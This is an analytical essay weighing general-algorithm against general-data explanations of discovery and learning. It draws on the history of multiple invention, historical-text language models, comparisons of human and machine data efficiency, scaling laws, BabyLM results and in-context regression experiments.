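The guidance computer also had closer predecessors than its reputation suggests. The laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that designed it had already worked on guidance for the Polaris missile and on a computer for a Mars probe that never flew. But it had not trusted people's lives to integrated circuits, which were only a few years old, or to software that had to drop less urgent jobs when the computer was overloaded, as happened during the first landing.

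No part of Apollo seems to have been as far from its makers' experience as organic chemistry is from a chess player's. This favours the general-data view, though in hindsight almost any invention looks close to something already known. The choice of route is harder to explain on the coverage reading. The man with the most experience of rockets preferred the worse route, while Houbolt, a specialist in aircraft vibrations, campaigned for the better one. Houbolt had studied orbital rendezvous for a couple of years by then, so he was no beginner, but he had learned the new subject quickly enough to change the minds of people who had been in it much longer.

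### The same discovery, made more than once

If discoveries depend mainly on what people already know, several people with the same knowledge should often make the same discovery. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 apparent cases and concluded that once an invention's preconditions are in place, someone will inevitably make it. Kevin Kelly (2010) describes how they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. They found at least six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

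In the 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton used the list to argue that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* presents the hypothesis that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. To explain genius, Merton examined about 400 of the physicist Lord Kelvin's papers and found at least 32 discoveries that Kelvin later learned other people had made too. In his account, a genius does alone what would otherwise take many scientists. This is compatible with either view. The duplicates suggest that the knowledge was available to others, but Kelvin still made far more use of it than they did.

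Many cases on the list are only loosely the same discovery. The list credits the steamboat to five men, including Jouffroy, Rumsey and Fulton. Jouffroy ran a paddle steamer in France in 1783, Rumsey's boat of 1787 moved by pumping a jet of water out of the stern, and Fulton opened his commercial service in 1807. The historian Thomas Kuhn made a similar objection about the conservation of energy, whose supposed co-discoverers had worked on different problems and had not all said the same thing. A broad enough label can make a slow accumulation of different ideas look like one discovery with several discoverers.

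This objection doesn't apply to every case. Brian Potter's article *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* begins with the telephone. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for it a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Potter's other examples include the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

But even frequent duplication does not make discoveries inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two or more people reach for the same apple for about 264 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and nobody reaches for the remaining 368. If discoveries worked this way, duplicates would be common, but more than a third of the possible discoveries would go unmade. Ogburn and Thomas did not count discoveries that only one person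 made, and there is no way to count those that nobody made.

Simultaneous discovery is therefore good evidence that inventors need the right knowledge, and against the idea that only one exceptional mind could have succeeded. It is much weaker evidence that the learner is ordinary. The general-algorithm view also implies that Bell and Gray should have reached similar results if they had the same general learning algorithm and the same data.

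### Newton's alchemy and Einstein's last theory

Supporters of the general-algorithm view often cite Isaac Newton and Albert Einstein because each succeeded in several fields. Newton worked out the laws of motion and gravity, showed that white light is a mixture of colours, and invented calculus (as Gottfried Leibniz did independently). In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, explained the jittery motion of small particles in water, and proposed that light comes in packets of energy. He published general relativity ten years later.

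But these fields had a lot in common, as Einstein's argument for packets of light shows. He showed that the entropy of high-frequency radiation changes with its volume in the same way as the entropy of a gas. Since a gas consists of separate particles, he suggested that the radiation behaved as if it did too. He could make this connection because he had spent years on the statistics of heat, which he also used in his work on the particles in water. This example seems to fit the reusable-skill reading especially well.

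Newton worked on alchemy for decades and wrote roughly a million words about it, but contributed almost nothing to later chemistry. Nobody in his time had a reliable list of the elements, and no furnace can turn another metal into gold, because that requires changing the nuclei of its atoms. Even a perfect learner would have failed to make gold, though a very good one might have given up sooner.

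Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking, without success, for a unified field theory that would combine gravity and electromagnetism. He knew little about the forces inside the nucleus, which physicists were only beginning to understand, and he distrusted quantum mechanics, on which most later progress depended. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, suggests that great scientists have deep convictions that direct their search, and that Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole. This conviction is a prior, in the sense used in the no-free-lunch example. It may have helped him develop general relativity and then kept him working on the wrong problem for decades.

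So the same brain could succeed or fail depending on the evidence available and on whether its assumptions suited the problem. This suggests that the brain alone doesn't explain success. But other physicists had read the same journals as Einstein in 1905 without making his discoveries, and a sample of two hand-picked famous men is too small and selective to show how much of the difference was due to ability.

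### What happens when a star scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses a larger sample to study the related question of how much a field depends on its leading scientist. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

For each article on which a star was the senior author in the last five years of life, an algorithm compared keywords, titles and abstracts to find similar articles, and these made up a subfield. For example, an article on spore formation by the yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in all. For comparison, the researchers used 31,142 subfields around articles by stars who were still alive. They matched these articles to the originals by journal, year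 and number of citations, among other things. In outline, the estimate is

effect = change after the death in the star's subfields − change over the same years in the comparison subfields

The subtraction matters because publishing in both groups peaked about two years before the date of the death and then declined. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the death would have appeared to cause a decline that had already begun.

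The dead star's collaborators published much less in the affected subfields than they otherwise would have. Everyone else published 8.6% more on average, according to the 2015 working paper by Azoulay and colleagues. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles, the subfields did better overall than those that lost nobody. The increase came mainly from scientists in other fields, who cited a different literature and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited articles. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had kept these people out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field.

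This is decent evidence that a field rarely depends on one irreplaceable person, and it fits the general-data view of science as a collective effort. The success of outsiders especially fits the reusable-skill reading, since they brought ideas from elsewhere. However, a brilliant general learner could still hold a field back by being famous. The stars also came from a pool of 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, so few of the stars were comparable to Einstein. Article and citation counts measure activity better than discovery.

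### Could a machine discover relativity from old books?

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis has proposed a test for artificial general intelligence. He would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and consider it generally intelligent if it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that this would require inventing a new kind of explanation, which language models cannot do. In The Decoder's summary of his reasoning, models learn by reducing the error in their predictions, but Newton's physics had almost no known errors except a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel, and concluded that someone experiencing gravity or acceleration could not tell which it was. Zahavy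 accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions.

This concession matters for Hassabis's test, because Einstein published his principle about gravity and acceleration in 1907 and developed it in a 1911 paper. A system given the texts available in 1911 would already have the leap that Zahavy considers hardest. A 1906 cut-off would make the test stricter. Zahavy also understates how visible the problems with Newton's theory were. In that theory gravity acts instantly at any distance, but under special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. Anyone who read both theories could find the contradiction without a new measurement.

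Researchers have begun to train models from scratch on old text because the simplest way to run the test, telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911, does not work well. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a measurement by Li and colleagues in which a model told to ignore what it knew was still 52% short of real ignorance.

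The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computing. Since the twins share a learning algorithm, differences between them should come from their data. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did similarly on language understanding and arithmetic. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poorly transcribed scans. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books.

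Levine and colleagues also tested a series of such models on a task that was certainly out of domain, writing short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few example programs, and the models had 100 attempts at each problem. They did far worse than modern models, though performance improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions. But the model had 100 attempts and there were few sensible changes to make, so luck is also a reasonable explanation. The result supports the reusable-skill reading only weakly, at most.

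Relativity is well beyond such models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared their own TypewriterLM with other models in *A Language Model from 1913*, using multiple-choice science questions from school exams, where guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Text from | Weights (billions) | Easier questions (% correct) | Harder questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 |
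| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions that a project, Machina Mirabilis, has attempted a version of Hassabis's test. But when a model does little better than guessing on school science, its failure to find general relativity is almost no evidence about whether its learning algorithm is general.

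A success would also be hard to trust, because later material can get into the training data. An earlier, smaller talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws, and the 13-billion-weight model knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Later text gets in through books catalogued with the wrong date and through modern introductions and footnotes. Developers can also introduce a modern model's habits when they use it to train a historical model to hold a conversation. Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by allowing only answers made of words from the historical source, plus a short list of words such as "the".

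They checked for leakage partly by measuring how unexpected a description of an event is to a model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, models trained on old text showed a rise in the figure after their cut-off dates, while it stayed fairly flat for a modern model. This suggests that the cut-offs kept most later text out of the training data. A few later sentences may still have slipped in, and even one footnote about starlight bending near the Sun could spoil a test of whether a model can work out relativity.

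*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) instead makes a capable modern model unlearn a known algorithm and then asks the model to rediscover it. This avoids the weakness of models trained on old books, but the model keeps everything later authors built on the missing idea.

Even in a clean test, a strong model would not have the same resources as Einstein. Someone who read for eight hours a day for thirty years would read about 1.3 billion words, less than a hundredth of talkie's training text. But Einstein knew what falling felt like, and when he needed the geometry of curved space in 1912, he could ask his friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, where to find it.

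## How much data people and machines need: language, driving and video games

Few people read anywhere near 1.3 billion words, and the newest language models train on far more text than talkie did. On the general-algorithm view, people manage with less data mainly because they learn better, while on the general-data view they need little data for a new task because they have already learned most of what it requires from earlier experience.

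In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared people with machines in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of 18, so the total is

2,000 × 105,000 = 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million and estimates that a leading language model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, but the difference hardly matters at this scale. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as much as 200 million, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times as much. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is true only near the top of his range.

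His other main example is driving, which a teenager can learn in about 20 hours. He claims that Tesla and the driverless taxi company Waymo needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their systems as the teenager has had, even if all sixteen earlier years count as training. A rough check supports this better for Tesla than for Waymo. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software, and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo, or about 3,600 and 70 times the hours a sixteen-year-old has been awake. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and neither company necessarily uses every mile its cars drive for training.

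Patel draws on both views. He thinks AI has improved mostly because developers collected broader and better data, including demonstrations bought from experts, while people learn in some far more efficient way. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample-Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, argues instead that most of the gap in efficiency comes from unfair comparisons.

### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

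The essay's main objection to these comparisons is that they compare an experienced person with a network that starts from nothing. A teenager taking a first driving lesson can already judge distances, recognise a pedestrian and guess what a cyclist will do next. The essay treats the years before that lesson as a kind of pretraining. Language models also learn quickly after pretraining. They can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once.

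In a reply in the comments, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with all the data Waymo has collected. As a fairer comparison, he suggests a program that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then practises driving for 30 hours. He says no known general algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

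This argument is good evidence for the general-algorithm view because it compares a person and a machine that have similar data. The essay's author replies that such a model might be too big for a car's computer. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. But even at an hour a day, two years of driving is 730 hours, which is 24 times as long as Byrnes allows. The size of a car's computer also can't explain why nobody has demonstrated this in a simulator, where the model could run in a data centre. Perhaps nobody has tried hard enough, since a company that wants to sell driverless taxis has little reason to limit its own data.

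In a separate response to the point about earlier experience, Patel says educated people don't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but he thinks pretrained models still need huge numbers of examples for each new skill. This would be strong evidence for the coverage reading if it were generally true. But he doesn't measure how many examples a person and a pretrained model need for the same new skill, and the essay's examples of learning from a prompt suggest that the answer varies a lot between tasks.

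Evolution could also count as pretraining, but Patel argues that the human genome is too small to hold the results. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (He says 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each letter took a whole byte.) The brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has less than one bit for every 16,000 of them. Evolution therefore can't have set each synapse individually, the way pretraining sets each of a model's weights.

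This rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but not inheriting a prior, which can be short and still save a lot of data. In the two-bit example, a single assumption excluded ten of the sixteen possible rules. Evolution may also have given people useful goals for learning, such as curiosity. The essay's example is Agent57, a program that received extra reward for finding anything new and beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari video games in a benchmark. Byrnes doubts that such goals explain much of the gap and expects the main difference to be in the learning algorithm.

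### A video game without familiar objects

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know. In the game, a figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The researchers told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible. They then made versions with the same layout and solution but different graphics, and had 120 new people play each one. They also tried a version in which the ladders looked normal but worked differently.

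| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of the creature | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
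| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, since many players gave up. The researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to encourage people to finish.

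Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were just harder to see by training a program on a smaller game of the same type. The program learned by trial and error, with a reward for curiosity, and had no knowledge of keys or ladders. Plain blocks, decoys and confusing backgrounds made no significant difference. It took about twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar patterns as similar things.

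These results show that prior knowledge matters a lot, but it may not explain the whole human advantage. On a simple game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the program about 4 million. People made roughly 3,000 inputs a minute, so 20 minutes in the hardest version would take about 60,000, still nearly 70 times fewer than the program needed for the easier game. But the players still knew how gravity and arrow keys work, and that a game has a goal. Later programs are also far more efficient than this one.

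A commenter on the LessWrong essay cites a program that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people after general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals were written in by hand. This suggests that the right built-in assumptions could account for most of the difference in efficiency between people and machines in simple games, but it doesn't explain where people's assumptions come from.

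Dubey and colleagues point out that two-month-old infants expect an object to move as a connected whole, but children only come to recognize particular objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. In the game, hiding which things were objects hurt players' performance more than hiding what those objects were. The most useful assumptions therefore seem to appear earliest, perhaps too early for experience to have taught all of them. But people have to learn that keys open doors, so the players' use of such knowledge supports the reusable-skill reading.

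Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did, because it found prizes hidden elsewhere.

### How much the senses add

Children don't learn only from words. The LessWrong essay estimates how much information reaches a child's brain through the eyes, correcting an earlier calculation by LeCun. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, which carry roughly 10 bits a second each. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so the essay counts it as adding 20%. By the age of 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has received

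1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information, at about 4 bits per token. The child has therefore received about 15 times as much information as the model, even without counting the other senses.

Patel's total for everything a person senses before adulthood is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the essay's estimate would be 600 trillion tokens. The difference depends on how much of what people see is new to them. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, calls the raw rate meaningless because most of the input is so predictable. Someone looking at a screen in a room receives nearly the same picture every second. Attempts to measure the content of an image usually put it at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

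Blind and deaf people provide a better test. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of sensory data is visual, though he says he hasn't double-checked this. He notes that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, yet have fully general intelligence. If general intelligence required huge amounts of sensory data, losing most of it should do much more harm.

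The argument is weaker if the other senses carry more data than Byrnes thinks. The LessWrong essay suggests that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together double the total, in which case blindness would remove only half of it. That would still be a large loss if the amount of data were what mattered. A more plausible version of the sensory argument is that children need some experience of objects, through any sense, to make words meaningful. A blind child can learn what a cup is by holding one, which takes very little data.

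Children also choose what to look at and ask about, which could make each example more useful. Gwern doubts this explains the gap, since children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

### Practice in an imagined world

A person who has nearly hit a parked car can think about what would have happened if they had braked a little less, without repeating the experience. Model-based reinforcement learning gives a program a similar ability. The program learns a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and uses the predictions to plan or practise. The LessWrong essay suggests that the brain probably does something like this, and that its absence from language model training explains part of the gap.

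Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned from 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. It then practised entirely inside its own model of the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game during training. Earlier programs that imitated human players had used 100 times as much data and did worse. Dreamer 4 learned most of what it could about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours came with a record of the players' key presses.

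EfficientZero V2 (2024) is a closer comparison with people because it starts without any recordings of human play. It had 400,000 frames of each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours. Researchers score such programs with

normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

so 0 is no better than random and 1 matches the human score. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43, with a median of 1.29. These figures hide large differences between games. It beat the human score on 15 of the 26, including about 112,000 points against 36,000 on Crazy Climber. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare and players have to search for clues, it scored 100 and the human about 70,000.

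Neural networks therefore no longer always need vastly more play than people to learn a video game. The program does well mostly at games that frequently reward quick reactions, and badly at many games that require long plans or exploration. The essay attributes these failures to missing prior knowledge, which fits the results of Dubey and colleagues, but the failures could also come from poor planning.

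Byrnes thinks imagined practice should count as well as real practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, played 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, he would still consider 40 million the important number for understanding how it learned. When people replay a memory or imagine a chess game, they mostly stop attending to their surroundings, so imagining takes time they could use to gather new data. Another commenter wonders if the brain might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes doesn't find this plausible.

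His objection is right if we are comparing how efficiently two algorithms learn from practice, but for a robot that breaks whenever it falls, the number of real attempts matters more. A lack of world models also can't be what holds driverless cars back, because Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside them. The essay accepts this and attributes the problem to the car's small computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each.

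Byrnes also disagrees with the essay about how much computing better sample efficiency would require. According to the essay, most improvements will probably use more computing for each real example, since a program has to build its model and practise inside it. Byrnes expects researchers to find an algorithm so much better that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI with human-level abilities. None of the programs described here comes close to that, so for now his estimate depends mostly on his theory of what the brain is doing.

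### What a bigger brain could save

The LessWrong essay gives brain size as another possible explanation of the gap, because larger models need less data to reach the same error. It compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with the rumoured 10 trillion weights of one of the largest language models. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times as large as the model.

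Patel replies with the scaling law from the discussion of *Limits to Learning*,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. He claims that even infinitely many weights would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 10. The calculation starts with a developer who has a fixed computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model with 1% more weights has to train on about 1% less text. The size term, A/N^α, then falls by about α% of its value, and the data term, B/D^β, rises by about β%. At the best split between size and data, the two changes cancel out:

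α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and together they add up to 1 + β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It reaches the same error with a smaller amount of text, D′, when

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With DeepMind's original constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data behind those constants and found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, 0.348 and 0.366, give a factor of about 7, so Patel's figure is about right. With only 15 times as many weights, the saving would be a factor of about 4.

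The saving is larger for a model that trained on more text than was optimal for its size. Developers often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. If the model had *k* times the optimal amount of text, its size limits it more, and the factor becomes

(1 + (β/α) × k^β)^(1/β)

With the corrected constants, this factor is about 29 for a model trained on ten times the optimal amount of text and about 180 for one trained on a hundred times. Patel's limit of about 10 therefore doesn't hold for every model. But at the low end of his estimate, models use 50,000 times as many words as people, so even a factor of 180 would leave them using nearly 300 times as many.

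The law also gives a strange result if applied literally to people. According to the corrected formula, a model as large as the brain trained on 200 million tokens would predict text no better than a 54-million-weight model trained on 1.4 billion tokens. The smaller model would be less than half the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Adults understand far more than such a model does, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. However, people are also worse than language models at predicting the next word, so prediction error is a poor measure of what people have learned.

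Another reason to doubt that the law applies to brains is that they are far outside the range of the models DeepMind tested. Those models had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and trained on at least 5 billion tokens. The brain has about 9,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had weights, and a child hears far fewer than 5 billion words. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, whose errors were unexpectedly high. A person gets about one word for every 750,000 synapses. If the fit gets even worse at such extremes, extra weights would save even less data than Patel calculates.

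Researchers also disagree about the form of the law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it is least accurate when a model is very large or very small for its data, because the effects of size and data depend on each other. They raise the sum of the two terms to a further power before adding E. This doesn't change the calculation above, because equal errors still require equal sums. Their fitted exponents for the old and new forms give savings of between about 3 and 14 times.

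*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) defends DeepMind's advice on how to divide computing between model size and training data, which held up when the researchers varied the original analysis. But advice that works for ordinary models may not be useful for a brain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) compared formulas that fitted the same training results at least as well as the one chosen by the standard method. When they extended the formulas to 300 times the computing of the largest run in each of four data sets, the estimates of how much computing a given error would require differed by factors of between 14 and 146. An extrapolation to the brain goes much further outside the data than that.

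The calculation is still evidence against the claim that current models would learn like people if they were bigger. It doesn't show that a better algorithm or prior would fail, and developers have had little reason to look for either while new text was easy to get. According to the LessWrong essay, training a model on the same text four times can help almost as much as training it on four times as much new text. Other methods have the model write new documents based on related ones, or train it first on patterns generated by simple artificial rules.

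### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how well a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that children need fewer than 100 million words to acquire a language, and that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Entrants in the main track can train a model on at most 100 million words. The organisers' own collection of text includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

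Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that repeats count towards a model's word allowance, so training on a thousand-word article ten times uses ten thousand words. In the main track the allowance is a billion words, enough to go through the whole collection ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that entrants can still use as much computing as they like for each pass. Entrants could therefore test whether a huge model makes up for little data, but one of the organisers' main reference models in 2025 had only about 120 million weights.

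When the amount of data is fixed, a better result has to come from the choice of text or from a better learner. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the most popular approach was to present text in a planned order, as a teacher might, but the best results came from changes to the network's design or to how it trained. This suggests that better algorithms can be found, though the gains so far have been fairly small.

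*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) gives scores for models that follow the 2026 rules. Its best model learns to divide words into pieces while it trains, instead of using a fixed division.

| Test | Guessing (%) | Standard GPT-2 design (%) | Best new model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammar | 50 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Properties of familiar and invented things | 50 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
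| Keeping track of what is in each box | 20 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

In the grammar test, a model has to give a correct sentence, such as "the keys are on the table", a higher probability than an incorrect one, such as "the keys is on the table". Both models do this well above chance, but they score close to chance when they have to work out what a box contains after someone has moved things in and out of it. A hundred million words seem to be enough for a neural network to learn much of English grammar, but not enough for it to learn what sentences imply about the world.

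This pattern gives some support to the argument about the senses, because children put things in boxes long before they read about it. It might also arise because some regularities are easier to find in text, since every sentence provides evidence about grammar but few describe where several objects are. The 2026 challenge has added Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). In a separate Chinese competition, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the winning team also trained its model to predict how words are pronounced, which a child learns just by listening.

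The BabyLM organisers also looked into testing some skills with a prompt alone, instead of first training the models further on each task. Charpentier and colleagues found that the models had been trained on too little data for in-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the parts of a network needed for in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 12 to 25 times as many words as Patel thinks a person encounters before adulthood. Children can learn a new word from a few examples long before they have encountered that many words, so they must acquire the ability in some other way or be born with part of it.

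## Small models trained on artificial tasks: when broad data produces a general method

Networks much smaller than the BabyLM models can acquire in-context learning from artificial tasks, which let researchers control exactly how varied the training is. Researchers can train one copy of a network on a few tasks and another on many, keep everything else the same, and test both on tasks that neither was trained on. It would be unethical to run this comparison between narrow and broad experience on children.

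### From sixty-four tasks to thirty thousand

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran this experiment on a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use. Each task had a hidden list of eight coefficients. Each input was eight numbers, and the output was the sum of each number times its coefficient, plus a little random noise. The network received up to 16 inputs from the same task, one at a time, and had to predict each output from the current input and the earlier input-output pairs.

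In the main comparison, the network trained on 128 million sequences regardless of the number of tasks. It therefore trained on each task about 2 million times when there were 64 tasks and about 4,000 times when there were 32,768, always with fresh inputs and noise.

Two formulas give the best possible predictions under different assumptions. If the training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of the coefficients is a weighted average of theirs,

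ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where wᵢ is the list of coefficients in training task i, xⱼ and yⱼ are the inputs and outputs in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The shares pᵢ add up to 1, and a task gets a larger share the better it fits the prompt. A network that follows this formula has memorised its training tasks.

If the coefficients could instead be any numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero, the best estimate comes from ridge regression, a standard statistical method,

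ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. No training task appears in this formula, so it works equally well on old and new ones. For tasks with a single coefficient, it reduces to

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training contains only two such tasks, with coefficients of 1 and 3, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiment. The prompt comes from a new task with a coefficient of 1.8, so inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 1.8 and 3.6. A coefficient of 1 gives errors of 0.8 and 1.6, whose squares add up to 3.2. For a coefficient of 3, the squared errors add up to 7.2. The memorising formula therefore gives the first task a share e^((7.2 − 3.2)/0.5) = e⁸, or about 3,000, times as large as the second's. It estimates a coefficient of almost exactly 1 and predicts 3.0 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates 9/5.25 = 1.71 and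 predicts 5.1, much closer to the correct 5.4.

The memorising formula does better than ridge regression on a familiar task. If the true coefficient is 1, the memorising formula again predicts 3.0, which is now right, while ridge regression predicts 2.9.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's errors closely matched those of the memorising formula. It did very well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues put the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), because training longer on the same tasks moved the network towards memorising below that point and towards ridge regression above it.

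This result is hard to reconcile with the coverage reading because the training tasks were only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. With 32 coefficients instead of eight, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁶, or 65,536 tasks. Even if each coefficient could take only two values, there would be 2³² possible tasks, or about 4.3 billion.

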